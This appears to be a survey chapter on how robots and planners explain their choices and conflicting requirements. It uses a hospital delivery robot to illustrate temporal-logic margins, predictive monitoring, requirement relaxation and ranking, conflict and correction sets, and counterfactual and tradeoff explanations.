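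Another common remedy is to pass margins through the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. *Learning Performance Graphs from Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations* (2022) and *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) both do this. It stops one huge margin from dominating a learning algorithm, but it doesn't change which requirement appears closest to being broken, because tanh preserves order. It turns 0.5 and 0.2 into 0.46 and 0.20, so R2 still has the smallest margin.

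Designers can also base the scale on experience. Atasever and colleagues fit theirs to a robot's own successful runs. If the delivery robot usually arrives three minutes early, half a minute to spare is tight, whatever share of the deadline it represents. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) requires a margin to rise with the probability of meeting the condition. This measure is probably closest to what people mean by "nearly broken", since being 20 cm from a wandering visitor is riskier than being 20 cm from a sleeping one. But it requires the machine to have a model of how everything around it moves.

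None of these scales is correct, so a machine that reports a single "closest" requirement relies on its designer's choice of scale. It can often avoid that choice by giving each margin in its own units: "I arrived with half a minute to spare and passed a porter with 20 cm to spare." The nurse can then tell which margin worries her. This works for three requirements but probably not for thirty.

### Watching a margin shrink

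The calculation so far assumes that the run is over. While the robot is still moving, its margin depends partly on what happens next, so *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2015) computes a range of possible margins instead of a single number. Once the robot has passed the porter, R2's margin for this trip can't rise above 0.2 m, because "always" keeps the smallest value, but it can still fall if somebody steps out of a doorway.

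Newer monitors predict the future margin so that the machine or its operator can act before a breach. This is difficult because a situation can often develop in several distinct ways. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car approaching a junction where turning left or right would be safe and going straight on would break a rule. A single interval covering all three manoeuvres runs from clearly negative to clearly positive, so it does not show whether a breach is likely. The paper's monitor learns from recorded runs to generate possible futures, groups them by manoeuvre, and computes a separate interval for each group. It then uses conformal prediction to calibrate the intervals so that each contains the true margin with a chosen probability. A delivery robot with such a monitor could explain that it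 stopped at the lobby door because going on would probably have taken it within a metre of somebody, and waiting would not.

Operators also change their requirements, and a monitor trained for one formula may be useless for the next. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for machines that have only camera images. Its monitor estimates the margins of a fixed set of building blocks, such as "always clear of pedestrians over the last few steps", and a single calibration gives a lower bound for each. The operator can then combine the blocks into a new rule with "and" and "or", and the machine computes a valid lower bound for that rule by taking minimums and maximums, without retraining. The bounds held at the guaranteed rate on real driving data from Waymo. A rule that needs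 a block outside the set still requires new work.

### Relaxing requirements that collide

A prediction may show that every available action will break a requirement. Chu and colleagues consider a drone that carries an organ to a hospital. One program keeps it flying fast enough to arrive in time, and another makes it land when the battery drops below 40%. In strong winds the battery drains early and the two programs issue opposite commands. The usual solution is to give one program priority, so either the organ is lost or the drone flies on with no landing rule.

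Chu and colleagues instead let the drone relax its requirements as little as possible, within limits the user sets beforehand. Here the landing threshold may drop from 40% to no less than 20%, and the delivery requirement may not change. In general, the system can lower a threshold, shorten the window of an "always" or lengthen the window of an "eventually". It does not change the window of an "until", because lengthening it gives the awaited event more time but also requires the other condition to hold for longer. The size of a relaxation is the amount it adds to the margin. For the drone that dipped to 3 m, shortening the rule's window to the first time step raises the margin from −2.0 to 1.0, a relaxation of 3.0. An optimiser searches for the actions and relaxed rules with the smallest total relaxation. Since this total adds up margins from different requirements, the choice of scale affects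 which one is relaxed.

Chu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the organ drone and on a surveillance drone that had to avoid both a pursuer and the edge of its map, with 25 random scenarios each. The method did better than fixed priorities on the original rules, averaged over the two conflicting requirements. The optimiser took about 0.28 seconds per decision, within the half-second control cycle. But the user's limits did not always hold. In some scenarios the surveillance drone could no longer avoid the edge and no permitted relaxation existed. The margin for the edge fell to −22.26 at worst, compared with −46.26 under fixed priorities. Chu and colleagues conclude that priorities may be better when one requirement is critical, such as emergency braking.

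This kind of system records which rule it changed and by how much, which is useful for explaining its behaviour. The drone could report that it lowered the landing threshold to 27% to deliver on time. An operator would also want to know when the original threshold was restored, and *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (2024) combines relaxing requirements with restoring them.

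### Breaking the least important rule first

Halder and colleagues rank the requirements instead of relaxing them. Their planner compares two paths on the most important rule and moves down to the next rule only if the paths tie. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, letter by letter. Ranking avoids the need for weights, which Halder and colleagues criticise because weights suit one situation and not the next, are easy to misread and usually need a common scale.

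If violations are exact numbers, a path that breaks the top rule by 3.005 would rank strictly above one that breaks it by 3.006, even if it were much worse on everything else. The planner therefore sorts violations into grades, with 0 for none, and treats paths with the same grade as tied.

In their main example a broken-down car blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third.

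| Path | Collision | Progress | Lane | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes the car and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| passes the car and does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| passes the car, gets furthest and does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| stays in the lane and makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined score is 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane. The multipliers are large enough that the lower rules together can never outweigh one grade of a higher rule, so an ordinary optimiser minimising this score will follow the ranking. The machine can also convert the score back into grades. From a score of 5, it can report that it left the lane briefly to get past the car, because progress ranks above staying in the lane.

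In 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules, the planner took 0.38 seconds on average. The traditional method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and found no solution in 51.3% of the scenarios. When both methods found one, their solutions were nearly equal in quality.

Ranking removes the need to compare metres with minutes, but someone still has to decide how large a difference must be to change a grade. The third path in the table gets slightly further than the second and would win if the planner compared exact figures. It loses because someone decided that the difference in progress was too small to count. For most rules, Halder and colleagues had to set a separate limit on the largest violation that the grades distinguish, and they leave automating this to future work.

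They also found that the ordinary margin was a poor measure of violation because it records only the worst moment. A car that leaves its lane by a metre and returns has the same margin as one that leaves by a metre and stays out. Their own measure also includes how long the violation lasts.

### What a looser limit would be worth

In optimisation theory, the shadow price of a limit is the improvement in the best achievable result per unit of loosening, for a very small change. An operator can use this to estimate what she would gain by relaxing a requirement. If *V*(*b*) is the lowest achievable value of the objective being minimised when the limit is *b*, and a larger *b* is more lenient, the shadow price is −d*V*/d*b*.

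Suppose the robot is crossing an open hall along a 10 m line, with a visitor standing exactly in the middle of it. It must curve around her at a distance of at least *r*. The shortest such path has length

2√(25 − *r*²) + 2*r* · arcsin(*r*/5),

and differentiating with respect to *r* gives 2 arcsin(*r*/5), which is about 0.40 when *r* is 1 m. So reducing the required distance by 10 cm would shorten the trip by about 4 cm. The margin here is zero, as the robot keeps exactly 1 m away, and yet the nurse would gain almost nothing by relaxing the rule slightly.

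A limit with room to spare has a shadow price of zero. On route C this correctly rules out the deadline as the requirement under pressure. But R2 also has room to spare, so its shadow price is zero too. If the nurse lowers the distance from 1.0 m to 0.9, 0.8 or 0.7 m, the fastest permitted route still takes 9.5 minutes. At 0.6 m the lobby becomes available and the time drops to 7 minutes. A shadow price misses this drop because it measures only the effect of very small changes. R3 has no shadow price because the robot either enters the ward corridor or doesn't, so the limit can't be relaxed by a small amount.

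In a convex problem, deleting a limit that the best solution meets with room to spare does not change that solution. A problem is convex if any blend of two permitted options is also permitted and its score is at least as good as the same blend of their scores. Choosing a path around a visitor is close to convex once the robot has decided which side to pass her on. Choosing between a hospital's lobby and its service corridor is not convex, because no route is a blend of the two. Most decisions that people ask machines to explain involve a choice between separate options like these.

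### Closeness and influence

Margins are good for warnings. A nurse who wonders whether tomorrow's delivery might be late should be told that today's arrived with half a minute to spare. But margins are much less reliable for explaining why a machine acted as it did.

Suppose the porter by the linen store leaves, so that the nearest person on route C is now 5 m away. R2's margin grows from 0.2 m to 4 m, and on any of the scales in the table the robot would now name the deadline as the requirement closest to being broken, even though R2 is still what keeps it out of the lobby. A requirement that steers a robot away from people will often have a large margin on the chosen route, because the robot has avoided them. In the open hall, where the robot curves around the visitor with nothing to spare, the requirement with the smallest margin is also the one that bends the path, but a small margin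 alone does not show whether a requirement shaped the route.

Better sensors or a better scale would not solve this. Cairoli and colleagues criticise earlier predictive monitors for measuring how well a system will meet a requirement without indicating what causes a predicted breach. Jureta (2015), in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering*, notes that one can check whether a system design meets its requirements by looking at that design alone, but showing that it is the best one requires comparing it with at least one other. The same distinction applies here, because a margin on route C is calculated from route C alone. R2's margin of −0.4 m in the lobby kept the robot out, but to show that this margin decided the robot's choice, the machine has to work out what it would have done without R2.

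## How can a machine find requirements that cannot all be met?

Suppose the nurse needs the medicine sooner and cuts the delivery robot's deadline (R1) from 10 minutes to 8. She still wants the robot to stay 1.0 m from people (R2) and out of the ward corridor (R3). Every route now breaks one requirement.

| Route | Meets | Breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A, lobby (7 min, 0.6 m from a person) | R1, R3 | R2 |
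| B, ward corridor (7.5 min, 1.5 m) | R1, R2 | R3 |
| C, service corridor (9.5 min, 1.2 m) | R2, R3 | R1 |

She can see from the margins that route C would be a minute and a half late and that route A would pass 0.4 m too close to somebody, but not which requirements clash or which of them she could drop to make the rest achievable. The machine has to test requirements in groups to work that out.

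### When there is not enough time or energy

An ordinary planner either finds a plan that achieves every goal or reports failure. Oversubscription planning deals with tasks in which time, energy or some other resource is too scarce for every goal, such as a Mars rover's mission when the battery cannot power all the requested measurements. Eifler (2025), in *Explaining Goal Conflicts in Oversubscription Planning*, defines such a task as

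(*V*, *A*, *c*, *I*, *G*ₕₐᵣ𝒹, *G*ₛₒfₜ, *b*).

The variables *V* describe the state of the world, *A* is the set of available actions, *c* gives the cost of each action and *I* is the starting state. Every plan must achieve the hard goals and cost no more than the budget *b*. The soft goals are goals the user would like to achieve but may have to give up.

With many planners of this kind, the user puts a value on each soft goal and the planner searches for the plan with the highest total. Eifler doesn't use these values, because people often can't say which goals they would trade for others until they have seen some plans. The planner produces a plan, the user asks about the goals it misses and decides which ones to insist on, and the planner searches again.

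For the nurse, reaching the ward is a hard goal and R1 to R3 are soft. Two of these, R3 and the deadline, have to be reformulated first. A soft goal is a fact about the final state, but R3 concerns the whole route, so the planner needs a flag that switches on if the robot ever enters the ward corridor. R3 then becomes the goal of finishing with the flag off. Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, use such flags for requirements like avoiding a certain road or sending two packages in the same truck, and Eifler's thesis extends the idea to formulas in temporal logic. The deadline would normally be part of the budget, which applies to every plan and which the user can't ask about. Making it a soft goal lets the nurse trade it against the other two.

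### Conflict sets and correction sets

Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, define two kinds of group. Let *G* be all the requirements under discussion.

- A **conflict set** is a group *C* ⊆ *G* such that no plan meets all of *C*, but for every smaller group inside *C* some plan does.
- A **correction set** is a group *R* ⊆ *G* such that some plan meets everything in *G* except *R*, but no plan would if the user kept any member of *R*.

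With the 8-minute deadline, some route meets each pair of requirements, but no route meets all three. The only conflict set is therefore {R1, R2, R3}. Dropping any one requirement lets the robot meet the other two, so there are three correction sets: {R1}, {R2} and {R3}.

Either collection can be computed from the other. A group "hits" a collection of sets if it contains at least one member of each, and it is a minimal hitting set if it would miss one of them without any of its members. The correction sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets:

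correction sets = HIT(conflict sets).

Removing requirements makes the rest achievable only if at least one is removed from every conflict set, and one from each is enough. Conversely, each conflict set contains at least one requirement from every set of removals that makes the rest achievable.

A rover task from the 2020 paper is less symmetrical. The rover is asked for a soil sample, a rock sample and an image, but doesn't have the resources for all three. The conflict sets are {soil, image} and {rock, image}. Dropping the image resolves both conflicts, and so does dropping both samples, but dropping only one sample leaves the other in conflict with the image. The correction sets are therefore {image} and {soil, rock}. Both count as "smallest" because the term here means that a set has no unnecessary members, even if another set has fewer.

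### Computing every conflict set

Eifler and colleagues search through the groups of soft goals, calling a planner to test each one. If a plan meets a group, it also meets every smaller group inside it, and if no plan meets a group, adding requirements won't help. This spares the search many tests. The version they call systematic weakening works downwards:

1. Test the full set of requirements.
2. If no plan meets it, remove each requirement in turn and test the smaller groups that result.
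3. Continue below every group that fails, and stop at every group that some plan meets.
4. Report each failed group that becomes achievable whichever single requirement is removed. These are the conflict sets.

Systematic strengthening starts with the empty group and adds one requirement at a time, stopping at groups that fail. For the nurse's three requirements, weakening needs four tests, one for the full set and one for each of the three pairs. Strengthening needs eight, because it tests every smaller group before it reaches the full set and finds the failure. Strengthening is more efficient when small groups already clash.

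Either way, *n* requirements form 2ⁿ groups, and in the worst case the number of planner calls grows at that rate. The number of conflict sets can also be very large. If a machine can meet any 9 of 20 similar requirements but never 10, every group of 10 is a conflict set, and there are 184,756 of them. In Eifler's experiments with Gripper, a standard test problem in which a robot carries balls between rooms, one task had 74,613 conflict sets. This is the number of ways to choose 6 balls from 22, which would fit a budget that allowed any 5 of 22 balls but no more. Most tasks had far fewer conflict sets, and half of those Eifler analysed had fewer than six or seven, depending on the budget.

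When the conflict sets follow a pattern, a list presents them poorly. In a card game from the 2020 paper, the player can finish any two suits but not three, which gives four conflict sets of three suits each. The paper suggests replacing them with one sentence saying that the player can finish only two suits. It leaves open how a program would detect such patterns.

Eifler and colleagues tested how practical the search is by running it on 1,517 planning tasks, with a limit of 30 minutes per run. They set the budgets to a fraction of the lowest known cost of achieving everything. For comparison, they ran an existing planner that only has to find one best plan.

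| Budget, as a share of the full cost | Every conflict set found (best version) | One best plan found |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,026 tasks | 1,088 tasks |
| 50% | 714 tasks | 828 tasks |
| 75% | 580 tasks | 705 tasks |

Finding all the conflicts was not much harder than finding the best plan, although both become difficult as a larger budget gives the planner more possibilities to search.

The machine has less to compute if it needs to answer only one question. For example, to find out what an 8-minute delivery would rule out, it can treat the deadline as a hard goal and look for conflict sets among the other requirements. Each requirement named in the question halves the number of groups left to test.

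Repeated planner calls also explore much the same states each time. Eifler therefore describes a method that explores the states once, noting which soft goals each one satisfies and keeping the largest achievable groups. It skips any state that cannot lead to anything new. The requirements missing from a largest achievable group form a correction set, and the hitting-set relation then yields the conflict sets. The table of the nurse's three routes shows what such an exploration would produce in a small case. The routes miss R2, R3 and R1 respectively, so the only minimal group that hits all three correction sets is {R1, R2, R3}.

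### What approximate methods give up

Exact computation still fails on many problems of realistic size, such as unloading Airbus's Beluga transport aircraft, where parts have to pass through a system of storage racks and reach the factory in a required order. Eifler, Fišer and colleagues, in *Iterative Oversubscription Planning with Goal-Conflict Explanations*, handle larger tasks by considering only plans that stay close to a learned policy, a neural network that recommends an action in each state. In one version, a plan may depart from the recommended action at most *r* times.

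The drawback is that the machine may report conflicts that don't exist. Suppose the delivery robot's policy includes the lobby and the service corridor but never recommends the ward corridor, and *r* is too small to reach it. The robot would report the conflict set {R1, R2}, implying that it can't both arrive within 8 minutes and stay a metre from people, even though Route B does both. The nurse would not learn that she could solve the problem by opening the ward corridor, because R3 would not appear in the explanation.

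The error can only make requirements look more incompatible than they are. As long as the full set of requirements is truly unachievable, every approximate conflict set is part of a true one, as {R1, R2} is part of {R1, R2, R3}. An honest answer also has to mention the restriction, so "you would have to forgo the distance requirement" becomes "you would have to forgo the distance requirement or let me depart further from my usual behaviour". The user can then raise *r* and wait longer for a better answer.

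In all 12 test domains, the method fully explored plans with up to three departures in at least as many tasks as the exact method solved. But on tasks small enough to solve exactly, running the ordinary search and stopping it early came closer to the true answer in the same time in 9 of the 12 domains. The learned policy helped most on large tasks. In four domains, with a budget of 75%, it helped find more than twice as many achievable combinations of goals, on average, as the ordinary search did when stopped early.

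Eifler's thesis mentions the possibility of the opposite compromise, which is to compute only some of the exact conflict sets. Every reported conflict would then be real, but a correction based on the incomplete list might fail because it might not resolve the missing conflicts.

### "Because then you would have to forgo …"

Suppose the robot proposes route C and the nurse asks why it won't arrive within 8 minutes. Let *Q* be the requirements she asks about and *T* those that the proposed plan meets. The machine takes every conflict set that lies within *Q* and *T* together, removes *Q* from it, and keeps the smallest remainders:

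answer(*Q*) = min { *C* \ *Q* : *C* is a conflict set and *C* ⊆ *Q* ∪ *T* }.

Here *Q* is {R1}, *T* is {R2, R3}, and the answer is the single set {R2, R3}. The robot can say, "Because then you would have to give up either the one-metre distance or the rule about the ward corridor."

The user has to give up at least one requirement from each set in the answer, but this is easy to misstate in words. In the 2020 paper's example, there are four lift passengers, *p*0 to *p*3. When asked why the plan doesn't transport *p*3, the system is supposed to answer that nobody else could then travel. By the paper's own list of conflict sets, that answer is wrong, though it would be right if the question were about *p*2. Transporting *p*3 rules out transporting *p*2 and rules out taking *p*0 and *p*1 together, but *p*3 could travel with either one alone.

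Sometimes the answer is empty, which means the plan could have met the requirement without giving up anything else. The planner had to achieve only the hard goals and those the user insisted on, and it did no more. No conflict explains the omission in this case, so an explanation that cited one would be false.

Fouilhé and colleagues extend the method to other questions, which they collected by interviewing future users of a planning system at a manufacturing company. For the nurse and route C, their rules give these answers:

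| Question | What the machine uses | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why don't you arrive within 8 minutes? | conflict sets | That clashes with keeping both the distance and the corridor rule. |
| What if I insist on 8 minutes? | conflict sets | You could no longer have both of those. |
| Can you arrive within 8 minutes? | conflict sets | No. |
| How can you arrive within 8 minutes? | correction sets | Drop the distance requirement, or drop the corridor rule. |

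The machine answers the "can" question with just "no" because the question assumes that the user wants to keep everything the current plan achieves. To answer the "how" question, the machine takes the correction sets that keep the deadline, {R2} and {R3}, and removes from them any requirement the current plan already fails to meet. If the nurse insists on all three requirements, there is no plan to ask about. She can then ask why the task is impossible, which the machine answers from the conflict sets, or how to make it possible, which it answers from the correction sets.

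A language model translates the user's question into one of the fixed types of question and puts the resulting sets into ordinary words, but the planner and the conflict algorithms do the reasoning. Fouilhé and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now dated model, and found that it correctly identified both the type and the subject of the question in 91 of 100 randomly chosen cases. Most of the mistakes led to an unnecessary request for clarification or to an answer given without consulting the conflict algorithms. They didn't measure whether the model's summaries of the answers were correct. The summaries matter because even the family's afternoon of errands in their user study had 19 goals, 224 conflict sets and 313 correction sets. That is too many for a user to read through, so what the user learns depends on what the language model selects.

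### All plans or one example

To answer the nurse, the contrastive methods of Fox, Krarup and their colleagues would instead generate a plan that arrives within 8 minutes and compare it with the original. If the planner happened to produce route B, the comparison would show that the robot uses the ward corridor. The nurse might conclude that a fast delivery always requires that corridor, although the lobby would also work. She would also see that route B keeps 0.3 m further from people than route C, which is irrelevant to her question.

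Eifler and colleagues describe their own answer as universal because it covers every plan that meets the deadline, and each of those plans breaks R2 or R3. This claim is stronger, and the nurse needs it if she wants to know whether to keep looking for a better route. However, it covers only the plans in the robot's model, which may be out of date.

An example plan has advantages too. It takes one planner call instead of a search through many groups of requirements, and it shows her a route, its length and how close it comes to people. The conflict set doesn't show whether a plan misses the one-metre requirement by one centimetre or by 40. A system could sensibly give both, using the conflict set to set out the choice and one example plan for each option to show what it would be like.

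Neither answer explains why the robot proposed route C. The conflict set lists the three requirements without ranking them, and dropping any one of them would have resolved the conflict. If the robot dropped the deadline, the reason must be a priority or a default setting that the conflict set doesn't contain.

### When other people can make the task impossible

So far we have assumed that everyone's position is known in advance. In practice, a visitor may stand in the only doorway to the ward, and then the robot can't both keep a metre away from the visitor and reach the ward. No two of the written requirements contradict each other, but the robot can't guarantee that it will meet them all.

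In *Unsynthesizable Cores*, Raman and Kress-Gazit (2014) study this problem for robots whose instructions are written in temporal logic. A program tries to turn a specification into a controller that is guaranteed to satisfy it however the environment behaves, within stated assumptions. This can fail in two ways. The specification may be unsatisfiable, meaning that the robot could not fulfil it in any environment, such as an order to patrol two areas with no connection between them. Or it may be unrealizable, meaning that some permitted behaviour of the environment can prevent the robot from fulfilling it, such as when somebody may close the door between the two areas.

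In their example, a robot starts at the left end of a hallway and has four instructions, including its starting condition:

1. Start at the left end with the camera on.
2. Do not enter region 5 while sensing a person.
3. Always keep the camera on.
4. Visit the goal at the right end.

If the robot always senses a person, it can keep moving on the left forever without breaking a safety rule, but it will never reach the goal. Raman and Kress-Gazit call this livelock. In deadlock, the robot reaches a state in which every possible move breaks a rule.

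An earlier tool would have flagged the goal and all the safety rules, including the camera rule, which is irrelevant to the problem. Raman and Kress-Gazit isolate a smaller part. They write the specification as φₑ ⇒ φₛ, where φₑ states the assumptions about the environment and φₛ the robot's desired behaviour. A minimal core is a part φₛ* of φₛ for which φₑ ⇒ φₛ* has no controller, but removing anything from φₛ* makes a controller possible. In the hallway example, the core leaves out the camera rule. One way to find a core is to remove parts of the specification one at a time and check whether the failure persists.

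This is a conflict set for a robot that has to cope with whatever people do. The method looks for only one core, but a specification can have several, so an operator who repairs the first may run into another. Instead of dropping a requirement, the operator can also add an assumption to φₑ, which a correction set can't contain, for example that nobody blocks the doorway indefinitely. The robot then has a valid controller, but its guarantee holds only while the assumption is true.

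Few operators could read the core if it were shown as a formula. Raman, Lignos and colleagues had earlier connected this kind of analysis to ordinary language in *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*. Their system accepts spoken-style commands, builds a controller when it can, and otherwise explains what it can't achieve.

### Why do these requirements conflict?

A nurse who hears that her three requirements are incompatible may ask why. The conflict set doesn't explain why, since it only records that no plan meets all three. Eifler answers with the smallest relaxations of the task that would remove the conflict. In the rover example, the rover can't both photograph the ice and collect the rock sample because it would need one more unit of energy.

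The method needs a list of permitted relaxations, ordered from strict to lenient where they can be compared. A relaxation counts as an answer if it removes the conflict and no stricter one on the list does. Suppose the nurse lets the robot consider later deadlines in steps of half a minute, shorter distances in steps of 10 cm, and permission to use the ward corridor. Changing one requirement at a time, it would find three answers:

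- a deadline of 9.5 minutes, which allows route C;
- a distance of 0.6 m, which allows route A;
- permission to use the ward corridor, which allows route B.

The robot can't rank a minute and a half against 40 cm, so it presents all three and lets her choose. Unlike a shadow price, this method detects the sudden gain at 0.6 m, but the steps have to be well chosen. With 25 cm steps, the robot would ask her to accept 0.5 m when 0.6 m was enough.

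Each relaxation is a new planning task with its own conflict sets, so computing them all could take a long time. Eifler shortens the computation by working from the strictest task to the most lenient. Whatever the robot can achieve under strict limits it can also achieve under looser ones, so the program carries those results forward and explores only the states that the looser limits newly allow. People still have to supply the list of relaxations, and Eifler leaves finding suitable ones automatically to future work.

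A relaxation shows the nurse how to remove the conflict, which may be all she wants, but not what caused it. For example, she could learn that 9.5 minutes would be enough without finding out that the lobby is crowded.

Other researchers explain why a task is impossible by finding a point at which every attempt fails. *Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) uses simplified, solvable versions of the task to find subgoals that every valid plan would have to achieve, and reports one that cannot be achieved in the real task. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (2025) does something similar for systems that mix discrete choices with continuous motion, where the subgoal may be to pass through a doorway that all routes share. If every route to the ward used the same lift and the lift was broken, pointing to the lift would be a better explanation than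 any list of requirements. This approach is of little use for the nurse's problem, because her three routes fail in different places and for different reasons.

Another possibility, which Eifler and colleagues suggested in 2020, is to add further properties of plans that fill in the steps between one requirement and another. For the delivery robot, "goes through the lobby" would be such a property. The robot could then say that arriving within 8 minutes without using the ward corridor means going through the lobby, which means passing within 0.6 m of somebody. That would answer her question, but the robot can mention the lobby only if someone has thought to include it as a property.

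## How can a machine show that a requirement changed its choice?

With the original 10-minute deadline, route C meets all three of the nurse's requirements, so they don't conflict. She may still want to know which of them made the delivery robot take that route. The most direct way to find out is a counterfactual test, which means dropping one requirement, solving the problem again and comparing the results.

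| Requirement dropped | Fastest permitted route | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| none | C, service corridor (9.5 min) | |
| R1, deadline | C, service corridor (9.5 min) | none |
| R2, distance | A, lobby (7 min) | 2.5 min |
| R3, ward corridor | B, ward corridor (7.5 min) | 2 min |

R2 and R3 changed the choice. R1, the tightest of the three as a share of its threshold, did not.

The robot can also alter a requirement instead of dropping it, which shows the nurse how much she would have to relax it to change the robot's choice. R2, for example, would have to be lowered to 0.6 m. Loosening the deadline has no effect, but tightening it to 9 minutes would leave the robot with no permitted route, so "the deadline had no influence" means only that the robot would have done the same without it.

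This test takes one extra run of the planner per requirement. It gives a clear answer if the planner always finds the best route and no two routes tie. Many planners return a reasonably good plan rather than the best one, so dropping a requirement can change the result just by sending the search in a different direction.

### Turning a question into a constraint

People usually ask about decisions in a plan rather than about requirements. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people animations of three plans and collected 168 questions, of which 151 were contrastive "why" questions about such decisions. The most common kind asked why the plan included some action at all. The team's method starts from a question like this and works out what would have happened otherwise.

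In their main example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets between shelves, and only one robot can be at a shelf at a time. In the original plan Jerry carries both pallets and the job takes 20.003 minutes. A user asks why Tom doesn't load the second pallet from shelf 6. The system then does the following:

1. It turns the question into a constraint: Tom must load that pallet at shelf 6.
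2. It builds the constraint into the planning model by making the loading action set a marker and adding that marker to the goals.
3. It runs the same planner on the changed model and gets a plan that takes 23.502 minutes.
4. It checks the new plan against the original model, to make sure the robots could really carry it out.
5. It shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences.

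The user learns that the suggestion adds three and a half minutes to the plan. The cause is visible in the timings, where Jerry waits 11 minutes at shelf 5 with the first pallet while Tom comes back to shelf 6, loads the other one and clears the way. But the user has to notice this, and people who tried Krarup and colleagues' system expected a deeper explanation than highlighted differences. To compare plans automatically, a program needs defined properties. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) defines three: a plan's cost, its expected duration and its number of tasks.

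The method requires a full model of the task, and the user has to refer to actions and objects by the planner's names. The method is usually quick. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 questions at random about 12 standard planning problems. For each problem, the median question added less than four seconds to the planning time. The planner failed to find a plan for 86 questions within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems.

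Some of the new plans were better than the originals. In one transport problem, adding a constraint cut the plan's duration from about 256 to 171. A constraint can't improve the best possible plan, so the original must have been far from the best. When this happens, the right answer to "why not do it my way?" is that the user's way is better, and citing a requirement would be wrong. The planner may also include a suggested action without making any use of it. When the user asked for Tom to set up shelf 4, the new plan had him do so but never used the shelf, and was otherwise much the same.

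A more serious limitation is that Krarup and colleagues' method gives no reason when a strict requirement rules out the alternative. If the nurse asks "Why not the lobby?", the system adds the constraint that the robot must use the lobby. R2 still forbids this, so the planner finds nothing, and the nurse is told only that there is no plan. *Why Couldn't You do that?* does explain impossible alternatives, but it leaves for future work those that are possible and have too high a plan cost.

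The counterfactual test can identify which requirement ruled out the lobby. The robot keeps the constraint about the lobby and drops its requirements one at a time. Dropping only R1 or only R3 still leaves no plan, but dropping R2 allows route A, so R2 ruled out the lobby. The test also distinguishes R2 from R3, which affected the robot's choice but has nothing to do with the lobby.

*How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, a newer paper by Krarup, Coles and colleagues, makes a similar idea more general. In its example, a user asks why a delivery plan uses truck 1 when truck 2 is available. Forcing the planner to use truck 2 gives a longer plan. The program then removes parts of the problem, such as conditions on actions, from both the original version and the one that requires truck 2, until the two plans are equally long. If removing a bridge's weight limit makes them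 equal, the weight limit is a cause of the difference.

Two numbers measure how good such a cause is. Convergence is the share of the cost difference that disappears, and perturbation is the change in the original plan's cost, as a share of that cost. For the nurse's question about the lobby, dropping R2 makes both versions take 7 minutes, so convergence is 1. The original plan took 9.5 minutes, so perturbation is 2.5 ÷ 9.5, or 26%.

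Krarup, Coles and colleagues consider causes with no perturbation the most suitable for explanations. That makes sense because they are asking why one plan is worse than another. If truck 1 could already cross the bridge, lifting the weight limit wouldn't affect its plan. But a requirement that forced the robot onto a slower route always has some perturbation, because the robot would be faster without it. A program that looked only for causes with no perturbation would reject R2.

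### "Not worth it"

Not every requirement is strict. A hospital might prefer its robot to keep a metre from people but accept less if the detour were long enough. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, explain choices of this kind. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which each action leads to each possible next state with a known probability. The planner looks for a policy, which assigns an action to every state, with the lowest expected total cost. The cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is a weighted sum:

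*C*(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ *k*ᵢ · *QA*ᵢ(*s*, *a*).

Here *QA*ᵢ is the expected amount of objective *i*, such as minutes or collisions, that the action adds, and the weight *k*ᵢ is how much that objective matters.

To explain a policy, the program takes each objective in turn and looks for an alternative that does better on it:

1. Set a target θᵢ that improves on the current policy's value for objective *i*.
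2. Find the policy that meets the target at the lowest cost on the other objectives.
3. Report what the alternative would gain and what it would lose, and state that the gain is not worth the loss.

Step 2 is a constrained optimisation. Let *x*(*s*, *a*) be the expected number of times the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. The program minimises

Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · *C*⁽ⁱ⁾(*s*, *a*), subject to Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) · *QA*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) ≤ θᵢ,

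where both sums run over all states and actions. *C*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the original cost with only a small weight left on objective *i*, because the constraint already takes care of that objective. Further constraints make the robot leave each state as often as it enters it, and finish at the goal. A set of yes-or-no variables also allows only one action per state. Without them, the best solution might be to choose between two routes at random, which is harder to describe and makes little sense for a single trip.

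Suppose the delivery robot gets 1 penalty point per minute, 10 for each metre by which it comes too close to someone, and 3 for using the ward corridor.

| Route | Time | Distance | Ward corridor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, lobby | 7 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| B, ward corridor | 7.5 | 0 | 3 | 10.5 |
| C, service corridor | 9.5 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |

The robot chooses C. It can tell the nurse that no other route is shorter or uses the ward corridor less. Suppose it then looks for a route that saves at least a minute. A and B both do, and B worsens the other objectives less, so the robot replies, "I could arrive 2 minutes sooner by using the ward corridor. I decided not to, because saving 2 minutes isn't worth using the ward corridor."

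This answer is correct, but it doesn't mention the lobby. The method finds one alternative per objective, and the user doesn't choose the alternatives. Sukkerd and colleagues suggest that the target could come from a user's question, which would help if the nurse asked for a particular arrival time. To ask about the lobby, she would need to constrain the route, as in Krarup and colleagues' method.

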